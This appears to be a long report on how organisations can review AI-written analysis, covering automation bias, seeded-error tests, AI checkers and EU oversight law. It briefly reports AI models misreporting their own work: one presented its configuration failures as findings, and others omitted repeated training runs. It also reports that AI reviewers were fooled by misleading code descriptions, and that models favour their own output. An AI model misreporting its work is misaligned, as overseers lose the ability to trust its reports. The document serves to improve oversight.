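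People may rarely open cited sources even when they are asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. Even with the system whose links they used most, the students clicked only about 12% of the time. The study is very small, but its result agrees with those of larger studies.

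A link also leaves the reviewer to work out how the source supports the claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) criticises the experiment by Kim and colleagues for this. A link to a 200-page market report is of little use to a reviewer with five minutes, so each important claim should come with a page number and the relevant passage. The reviewer should still read that passage in the original document, because the AI system may have misquoted or invented it.

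The reviewer should make this check outside the chat in which the AI system wrote the briefing. If asked whether the restaurant survey is real, the system may only produce a persuasive defence of it. The reviewer can instead look for the survey in the list of publications on the website of the trade association that supposedly ran it. A news article that mentions the survey would add little evidence if its author relied on a similar AI-written text.

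Proving that a document does not exist is hard, and a reviewer could spend the whole hour trying. Whoever submits the briefing should therefore have to supply the document. If they can't, the company should treat the 5% share as unsupported.

### Why training and warnings are weak alone

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. A warning did not fully protect Skitka's students either.

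The cost-benefit argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues may explain this. A general warning doesn't make checking easier or more rewarding, and it doesn't identify which claim needs checking. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise AI products that tell users to "double-check" results but give them almost no way to do so. Timing may also matter. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which steps taken while doctors were making a decision improved diagnoses more than teaching them about bias did.

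Training is more promising when it teaches a particular skill. A reviewer who has never used official trade statistics will not find a wrong base year, however suspicious they are. An hour of practice with the tables would probably help more than an hour on the psychology of automation bias.

### What friction costs

Every extra step takes time from other checks. If reviewers in the purchasing department described earlier spent five minutes per briefing writing down their own view, the 24 briefings a week would use two of the 30 hours available. Opening sources takes longer, and it doubled the time taken in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

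People may also dislike the steps that help them. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found the forcing versions more complex. Those who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A satisfaction survey could therefore lead a company to remove a useful check. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more from the forcing versions, on average.

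Experts can disagree about whether the steps in a check are worthwhile. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype that asked ophthalmologists to hear the patient's story first, justify their decision and consider the opposite conclusion. The six who evaluated it had conflicting views.

Friction does not always feel like a burden. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between people who did the exercises and people who did not. Still, if a company requires a written view on every stationery order, staff will probably write a few careless words each time. The company should reserve such steps for decisions like entering a new country, and use seeded errors to test whether the steps raise the detection rate.

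### Reviewing the briefing in sixty minutes

For the coffee-machine briefing, the reviewer could divide the hour like this:

1. **Five minutes:** list the options and what each would need to succeed, before opening the briefing.
2. **Twenty minutes:** read the briefing and mark the few claims on which the recommendation depends.
3. **Twenty minutes:** trace those claims to their sources.
4. **Ten minutes:** recalculate the key figure from the original data.
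5. **Five minutes:** compare the briefing with the list and ask what is missing.

Reading ten pages takes up the whole second step, so the reviewer has to mark claims while reading, choosing those that would change the recommendation if they were false. An error about Polish café culture would not affect the decision, but the case for a subsidiary depends on four numbers: the size of the market today, its growth rate, the company's share and the sales needed to break even.

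A quick calculation shows how much room for error there is. With a 5% share, the company needs a market of €200 million in 2030 to sell €10 million. The market must therefore grow by at least 9.7% a year:

(200 ÷ 126)^(1/5) − 1 = 9.7%

The briefing's figure of 12% is not far above this, so the growth rate deserves a careful check.

Tracing each of the four numbers takes about five minutes. The finance department can confirm the break-even figure. The link for the market figures leads to a real statistical table that contains both €80 million and €126 million. The citation for the 5% share gives a title, a year and the name of a real trade association, but the association's website lists no such survey. The reviewer marks the share as unsupported and asks for a copy of the survey.

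A reviewer who stopped there could still miss the wrong base year, because both market figures do appear in the table. Checking the briefing's arithmetic would not help either. Growth from €80 million to €126 million in four years really is 12% a year. The reviewer has to redo the calculation with the years in the original table, which gives €80 million for 2019:

(126 ÷ 80)^(1/6) − 1 = 7.9%

At 7.9% annual growth, the market will reach about €184 million in 2030 instead of €222 million. A 5% share would bring in €9.2 million, which is below the break-even point. The company would need a share of about 5.4%, and it has no evidence that it can win even 5%.

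In the last five minutes, the reviewer compares the briefing's options with the list from the start and finds that the distributor is missing. The omission matters because a distributor may suit a smaller market. Suppose using a distributor is worthwhile once sales reach €2 million. A 2% share of a €184 million market would bring in about €3.7 million, which is enough for a distributor but far too little for a subsidiary.

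The ophthalmologists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* faced a similar problem with software that marked signs of diabetic eye disease on patients' images. The software saved time but did not screen for glaucoma or tumours, so a doctor who checked only the marked areas could confirm every mark and still miss another disease.

The reviewer could ask the AI system for evidence for and against each option, an approach that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls evaluative AI. This would give the reviewer a fairer comparison of the subsidiary and the acquisition, but it would leave out the distributor unless the system or the reviewer added that option.

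| Error | Step that catches it | Why an ordinary read-through would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented survey** | Tracing the 5% share to a document | The citation looks like a real one |
| **Wrong base year** | Recalculating growth from the original table | The briefing's arithmetic is correct for the years it gives |
| **Omitted distributor** | Comparing the briefing with the reviewer's own list | Nothing in the text about the other options has to be wrong |

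The reviewer should return the briefing with these three findings and a list of unchecked claims, such as those about wages and taxes. A subsidiary could still be a good idea, because the company might win more than 5% of the market. But the directors should not approve one until someone has found real evidence for the market share, corrected the forecast and added the distributor to the comparison.

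## Using AI to check AI output

Software could have done part of the reviewer's hour of work on the coffee-machine briefing. A script could have searched the trade association's publications for the restaurant survey, and an AI model could have suggested ways of entering Poland that the briefing left out. The company could also have let a model approve the briefing without anyone reading it. A missed error has different consequences in each of these uses.

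| | What it does | If it misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical check** | Applies a fixed rule, such as whether a total adds up | A reviewer may still find it |
| **AI critic** | Lists possible faults for a person to look into | A reviewer may still find it |
| **AI approver** | Decides whether the output can go ahead | The error takes effect |

### Mechanical checks

A mechanical check gives the same result on the same input every time, and fluent writing does not affect that result. It costs so little that an organisation can run it on every briefing instead of a sample. When something fails the check, there is usually a definite fault to fix.

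Mathematicians have taken such checks furthest. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) note that AI is rapidly solving very complex open problems in mathematics. If an AI system writes its proof in a form that Lean can check, people can know that the steps are valid without trusting the system or following its whole argument.

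People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether an equation has a solution for every whole number, but the formal statement covers only the positive ones. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of the narrower statement, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. Someone who understands the question has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

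Business checks have the same gap. A script that only looked for "€80 million" in the source table would pass the coffee-machine briefing, because the figure appears in the row for 2019. The script also has to compare the year.

A rule can be useful even if applying it requires no understanding of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. The model set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rule that halted the analysis whenever more than 5% of runs returned no answer would have exposed the problem.

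A rule for checking AI output is useful only if it covers the kinds of claims that contain errors. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked an AI model to predict what short programs would output, and extracted 1,257 factual claims from its reasoning. All 337 claims about program structure, which software can check without running the program, were correct. The few mistakes concerned values that arise only when the program runs, so checking the structural claims would have caught none of them. An organisation should base its rules on the errors it has already found in its own work.

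### AI critics

An AI critic might have found the missing distributor, which no fixed rule would have detected. The critic doesn't have to be very reliable, because a person checks each objection before acting on it. Suppose it makes eight objections to a briefing, two of them are right, and each takes three minutes to check. The reviewer spends 24 minutes to find two errors, which is worthwhile if an ordinary check would have missed them.

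An AI critic is most promising when it has a specific fault to look for. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four AI models statistics about companies' use of generative AI that showed correlation but not causation. The models pointed this out in at least 92% of their responses to academic questions, but in 7% to 18% of their responses to questions that called for practical advice. When Okumura then asked them, in one sentence, to reconsider the judgement in terms of cause and effect, 71% to 100% of the responses included the warning.

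The models evidently could recognise the problem but did not mention it while giving advice, which is a good argument for making criticism a separate step. However, caution was the right answer in all of Okumura's scenarios, so the experiment does not show whether the same sentence would also make a model doubt a well-supported conclusion. A purchasing department would need to know this, because false objections take up reviewers' time.

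A vaguer request to think again may do harm. In another of Liu and Gao's preliminary tests, a model judged whether pieces of code had security flaws, then revisited its verdicts in light of possible concerns. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes turned a correct judgement of repaired code into a false alarm. The test used only 30 pairs of flawed and repaired code.

Okumura put the second question to the same model in the same conversation. Walsh reports that the researchers who observed GPT-4 defending its answers to consultants recommend using separate "judge agents" instead, AI systems that criticise other systems' output while those systems work. A sensible reason to prefer a separate critic is that it has no earlier answer to defend, but the study logged consultants questioning GPT-4 and did not test judge agents.

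The critic also needs to see records of the work behind the finished document. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a better way of training AI models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. A critic could not have learned of Sol's repeats from its report, but could have counted them in the log of training runs.

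### AI approvers

An AI approver is most useful for work that nobody would otherwise check. Suppose a company produces 1,000 briefings a year on minor purchases, 40 of them are wrong, and its reviewers have no time to check any of them. An AI approver stops 70% of the wrong briefings and 5% of the sound ones. The reviewers then have 76 briefings to check instead of 1,000, and 12 wrong briefings go through instead of 40. A careful expert might have stopped more, but without the AI approver nobody would have checked these briefings.

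The same AI approver is much less attractive for major contracts, where the alternative is an expert. Replacing a reviewer who finds 90% of errors with a model that finds 70% would triple the number missed.

Whoever writes the material under review may also be able to influence the AI that reviews it. Liu and Gao cite research by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real security flaws from AI review systems. A supplier that knows a model screens its bids has a reason to try something similar.

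### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of errors and an AI checker misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the checker also misses 20% of the errors the reviewer missed, so 6% of all errors escape both. If the checker instead misses 60% of the errors the reviewer missed, 18% escape both. The table shows both cases for 100 errors.

| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
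|---|---|---|
| **Both find the error** | 56 | 68 |
| **Only the reviewer finds it** | 14 | 2 |
| **Only the AI checker finds it** | 24 | 12 |
| **The error escapes** | 6 | 18 |

The checker finds 80 errors in both cases, so its detection rate alone does not show how much it adds. When its misses overlap with the reviewer's, it finds only 12 errors that the reviewer missed, half as many as before. The reviewer adds even less, because 20 errors would escape with the checker alone, only two more than with both.

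Two checkers miss the same errors when those errors are hard for anyone to see, as omissions often are, or when both checkers rely on the same faulty source. Two AI models may also have learned the same mistake from similar training material. The overlap in missed errors could be especially large if the model that wrote a briefing also checks it, since it has already failed to avoid any errors left in the briefing.

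*Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes such an overlap without measuring it. An organisation that plants errors in briefings can measure the overlap by giving the same briefings to its reviewers and the checker.

### Models that favour their own work

Even a model that can find errors may judge its own work too leniently, a tendency called self-preference bias. This matters most when people would do the work better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. If a company let a model with this bias choose between briefings, the model could pick its own over a better one by a specialist.

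Buying a more capable model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could increase it.

A model may choose its own output because it is biased or because that output is better. GPT-4, now an old model, chose AI-written abstracts of scientific papers over human-written ones 77% of the time in a study by Laurito and colleagues that *AI Research Briefs* summarises. Either could explain that result. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models' preference for their own output remained after the researchers had allowed for quality, and extended to other models in the same family. A checker from a different developer is therefore a better choice than one from the same family as the model that wrote the briefing.

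The same paper notes that a model may simply rate a certain style highly and also write in that style. If so, hiding the author's name would not remove the bias, because the style would remain. Asking the model whether each claim matches its source would be safer than asking which of two documents is better.

### Judging open-ended work

Whether to enter Poland is partly a matter of judgement, and no source contains the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models assess work that depends on judgement. The models had to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92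 pairs of proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Nearly all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance.

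Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, because one model wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its assigned question. On 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. An AI approver might similarly pass a briefing that does an excellent job of comparing a subsidiary with an acquisition, even though the company should have been considering a distributor.

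The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had done little reasoning and could not search the web. People and models might both do better with more time. The results are therefore strongest as evidence about quick judgements, the kind a company would rely on if it used an approver to process thousands of documents cheaply.

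Models seem better at producing research than at choosing what is worth researching. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. But they also mention analyses that rate AI's ability to direct its own research above that of human experts.

*rTaste* (2026) tested AI agents on both proposing and judging experiments. The agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and chose among them. They predicted the experiments' outcomes better than a simple base rate would, but *rTaste* found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it had written down first.

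The order of the options can also change a model's answer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions, therefore asked each question twice, reversing the options the second time, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A model that always picked the first option would score zero on this test, but 50% if each question were asked only once. A company that asks a model to compare two suppliers' bids should also ask twice, reversing the order of the bids, and have a person compare them if the model's answer changes.

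### AI reviewers that trust other tools

AI reviewers show a form of automation bias themselves. In the main part of their study, published in October 2026, Liu and Gao gave AI models 916 pairs of functions (short sections of code). Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes falsely described a missing safeguard as present, and others falsely described a safeguard in the repaired code as missing.

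The share of real flaws that models detected was up to 19 percentage points lower with false assurances than with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the safeguard and found it. The models had the code and could have checked assurances in the same way, but they questioned them far less often.

Asking the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, raising accuracy by 18 points, but the improvement did not carry over to new code. A checklist of the analyser's concerns made one model worse in the preliminary test, because the model tended to label the code safe after working through the list.

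Checking each note separately worked better. The model compared each note with the code in a separate request, then saw which notes were false before giving its verdict. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The study covered only isolated C and C++ functions, so nobody should apply its percentages to supplier briefings. But many review systems invite the same problem. If one program marks a briefing "sources verified" and passes it to an AI approver, the approver may not check the sources again. The first program should instead pass on what it found, such as the page and sentence that support each figure, so that the approver can check it.

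### Whether AI checking can keep up

The strongest argument for AI checking is that it can keep up with the volume of AI output. If a department went from producing 40 briefings a week to 4,000, it could not realistically hire enough people to read them all, but an AI checker could read every one. Without AI checking, the department would have to leave some briefings unchecked or produce fewer of them.

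An AI checker that nobody has tested may add confidence without finding errors, and can even increase the number of errors missed. Suppose reviewers working alone miss 30% of omissions. The company adds an AI checker that finds only 10% of omissions, and the reviewers, seeing that a briefing has passed, look less carefully and miss 60%. Even if the misses are independent, 54% of omissions now go undetected (0.6 × 0.9), up from 30%.

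Testing removes much of this objection, because the time it takes need not grow with the volume of work. If 100 planted errors take an hour each to prepare, testing takes 15 minutes per briefing for a company with 400 briefings and nine seconds per briefing for one with 40,000. People can therefore supervise far more checking than they could do themselves.

This works for wrong prices, missing clauses and other errors that an expert can confirm. It works much less well for open-ended judgements, because right answers are hard to obtain. Baig and colleagues needed several researchers for each group of proposals and still ended up with only 92 usable pairs. A company can reasonably let a model check facts well before it lets one decide whether to enter a new country.

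### Testing a checker with seeded errors

The method for testing reviewers with seeded errors also works for an AI checker, and it is easier to run. The company can repeat the test as often as it likes and leave out the precautions that protect staff morale. A few additions make the results more useful:

1. Give the same briefings to reviewers, without the checker's comments, and record which errors each of them finds.
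2. Include errors that reviewers have missed in the past, since those are the ones the checker most needs to catch.
3. Add false assurances to some copies, such as a note that the finance department has confirmed a wrong figure, and see whether the detection rate falls.
4. Run everything several times, because a model's answer can vary.
5. Keep the planted errors out of any material that the company uses to develop or instruct the checker.

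Suppose the company plants 100 errors. Reviewers miss 30, and the checker finds 12 of those 30, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%. The checker finds 80% of all the planted errors, so if its misses were independent of the reviewers' misses, it would have found about 24 of the 30. The test is large enough to show that the checker tends to miss the same errors as the reviewers, but too small to measure the overlap precisely.

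A panel of several models, like the one behind the traffic light for physicians, needs to be tested in the same way, as a group. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model that writes the briefings or the one that checks them. A new writing model may make different mistakes, and a new checking model may miss errors that the old one caught.

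## Assigning responsibility for review

However well a company tests its reviewers and AI checkers, someone still needs to be responsible for stopping a bad briefing. If the company doesn't decide who, the person who asked for the briefing may expect the manager to check it, while the manager assumes it has already been checked. The invented references in Deloitte's report got past both the consultancy and the government department that paid for it.

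### Five ways to organise review

The table compares the usual arrangements. A company can also combine them.

| | Time | Knowledge | Power to refuse | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The user checks their own output** | Little, because the user has the deadline | Knows the purpose, but may not know the subject | Complete, but refusing means more work | Accepts whatever finishes the task |
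| **A manager signs off** | Often minutes per document | Broad but rarely detailed | High | Trusts whoever submitted it |
| **Two people review** | Twice the hours | Better if they know different things | Either can object | Each relies on the other |
| **An independent unit challenges** | Protected, if the unit has its own budget | Good at checking, but may not know the business | Only as much as senior management gives it | Raises objections that nobody has to answer |
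| **An auditor samples afterwards** | Plenty for each item | Good, with the benefit of hindsight | None over work already in use | Finds the error after the decision |

Self-checking is the cheapest arrangement, and the user often knows things nobody else does, such as a supplier's missed deliveries last winter. But a purchasing manager who needs a briefing by two o'clock has a strong reason to judge it good enough. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use AI agents must pursue their own goal while overseeing the system. Agents that repeatedly ask for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Self-checking suits work where an error would have minor consequences and the user would bear them.

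A manager can refuse a briefing more easily than a junior analyst can, but usually has less time to read it. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* suggests that time matters even for experienced reviewers. When a promotion cuts the hours patent examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion is unlikely to make an examiner less skilled, so the shorter time is the likelier explanation. A manager who signs 24 briefings in two hours has five minutes for each, and the signature is evidence of little more than trust in the people who submitted them.

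### Whether accountability makes people check

Telling people they will have to answer for a result may not make them check it more carefully. Mosier and colleagues tested this in the 1990s with professional pilots in simulated flights, and found that making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. When they looked at the data afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Those pilots may simply have been more conscientious people.

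Students responded differently from airline pilots. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This may be because pilots are already responsible for people's lives, so an experimenter can add little accountability, whereas a student in a simulator has nothing at stake. An office reviewer who never hears what happened to the briefings they approved may be more like the student.

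What the organisation holds reviewers accountable for probably also affects how carefully they check. A reviewer whose manager asks only about turnaround time has a reason to approve quickly. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the software may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. In the cockpit experiment with eighty students, those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to name the person responsible for a briefing before the AI system writes it.

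### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one, unless each makes less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

Skitka's team tested whether a second person reduces automation bias by having 144 students use the simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

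Pairs did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events or follow significantly fewer wrong directives than individuals. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive also made no significant difference.

Training led students to follow fewer wrong directives but did not reduce omission errors. Students who were told only that they could verify the directives followed 3.84 wrong ones on average. Those who were told that they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group but still more than two in five of the wrong directives. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusions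 in 2000.

Automation bias also persisted in a parallel study that NASA ran with pairs of professional pilots. That study had no pilots flying alone, so only the student experiment compares pairs with individuals. The student experiment was small for the number of conditions it tested, so a modest benefit from a second person could have gone undetected. The second student was also busy with arithmetic and watched the same screen as the first. Two reviewers who check a briefing separately and write down their findings before they talk might do better.

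Even then, a second reviewer takes time that could be spent checking other briefings. Suppose a department has 30 hours for checking, a check takes an hour, and each reviewer finds 65% of errors. With one reviewer per briefing, the department can check 30 briefings and find 65% of their errors. With two, it can check only 15. If the reviewers' misses are independent, they will find 88% of the errors in those 15, or 44% of the errors in all 30. Pairing reviewers prevents more damage only if an error in the double-checked briefings does about three times as much damage as an error in the others, so it is best reserved for the top risk tier.

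### Independent challenge and later audits

Banks have long checked analysis that its users cannot easily judge. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the quantitative models that banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. The regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. According to the guidance, this depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

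These conditions transfer well to AI-written briefings, although the guidance was about quantitative models in banks. A unit whose bonus depends on how quickly the company enters new markets has little incentive to question the coffee-machine briefing. A unit of statisticians might recalculate the growth rate correctly but never think of using a distributor. And if the sales director can ignore the unit's objections without giving a reason, the unit has no influence.

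An auditor can spend a whole day on one briefing because the sample is small. The auditor can also see patterns that no single reviewer would notice, such as one team's briefings all leaving out cancellation terms. But an audit in March can't undo a contract signed in January. Audits work best as a check on the other arrangements, especially if the auditor examines approved work that nobody had doubted.

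### Professionals advised by a biased system

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either to hire one for an arithmetic task or to lend one money. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

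Some professionals worked alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told each group which system it had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians.

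Gaudeul and colleagues call the overall pattern algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the system's grades clearly separated two applicants, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Yet the biased grades shifted their choices. An organisation therefore can't assume that reviewers who often overrule a system are free of its influence, and even a small influence can add up over thousands of decisions if it is always in the same direction.

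The experiment gives less evidence on whether the professionals overlooked the bias or accepted it. The generic system predicted performance well, so following it was profitable, and a participant could have noticed the bias and followed the system anyway for the money. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether past decisions had been right.

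EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring outcomes and showing decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment did not test these measures, but the interviews suggest why telling a reviewer to "be fair" would achieve little. A recruiter who believes the company wants the highest-scoring applicant needs explicit permission to choose someone else.

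### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

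The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the start date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards and the national bodies that will apply the rules.

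The EU AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the bias arises where people use the system, and that the deployer decides their workload, training and working conditions. For example, a provider could add a warning to the manual while the deployer gives each overseer 200 cases a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers should include making them aware of the bias, but Article 26 does not state this.

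Awareness may also be the wrong goal. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a law that names only over-reliance may encourage providers to make overseers reject too much output, and rejecting correct output can also harm people.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single approval can't prove that a person deferred to the AI, and for many decisions nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including how quickly people approved each case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. Some companies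 have little to show an inspector. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight.

The Act prescribes an organisational model for one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement where they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification matters because adding a second person helped little when both students watched the same screen.

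The older General Data Protection Regulation also limits how far a company can rely on nominal approval. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions in this sense.

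### Office work outside these rules

Most ordinary office work falls outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Systems used for briefings on supplier contracts, sales forecasts and plans to sell coffee machines in Poland are not normally among them.

Whether the rules cover an AI system depends more on how it is used than on the software. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The same AI assistant could therefore be outside the rules when it summarises a contract but inside them when a recruiter asks it to rank applicants. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on how to classify such systems.

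Some uses in the listed areas can also be exempt. A provider may decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this exemption assumes the human review is effective, although automation bias may have made it ineffective.

The AI Act's duty on AI literacy applies even to ordinary office use. It originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, so they only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. A company could probably comply by offering a course, even if its staff became no better at finding errors.

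A company that sets up a Polish subsidiary based on an invented survey may lose millions without breaking any of these rules. Organisations have to design their own review process for most AI-written analysis because nobody else will require one.

### The argument that oversight rules do harm

Lawmakers have good reasons to want a person involved. A person may notice a circumstance that the system's data left out, can stop the system when it fails, and can explain a decision to someone it affects. Naming that person also makes it clearer who should answer for the decision. Under Article 14, oversight is one safeguard among several, aimed at the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

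In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse. He says that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise describes people who treat human oversight as a "panacea".

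Suppose a housing agency decides that a system makes too many errors to run alone because it wrongly refuses 10% of applicants. The agency adopts it anyway, but requires an official to approve each refusal. If the official catches one wrong refusal in ten, the agency still wrongly refuses 9% of applicants. The official has barely changed the outcome, but the agency is now using a system it would otherwise have rejected.

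The official may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Flow-by-Flow* summarises the idea as responsibility without meaningful control. The manager with five minutes per briefing is in this position. If one of the 24 briefings proves disastrous, the log will record who signed it, but not who decided that two hours was enough for all of them.

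Green's objection is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present, and it doesn't show that oversight always fails. The physicians who saw accuracy figures and a traffic light reasoned better than those who didn't, and people who know more than the AI system about a task often improve on its results. Removing the official from the housing agency would also leave the 9% of applicants with nobody who could reverse the refusal.

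Green's proposal takes account of this by requiring a government agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before relying on that oversight. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case. This would move the burden of proof from critics, who currently have to show that oversight failed, to the institution that wants to depend on it.

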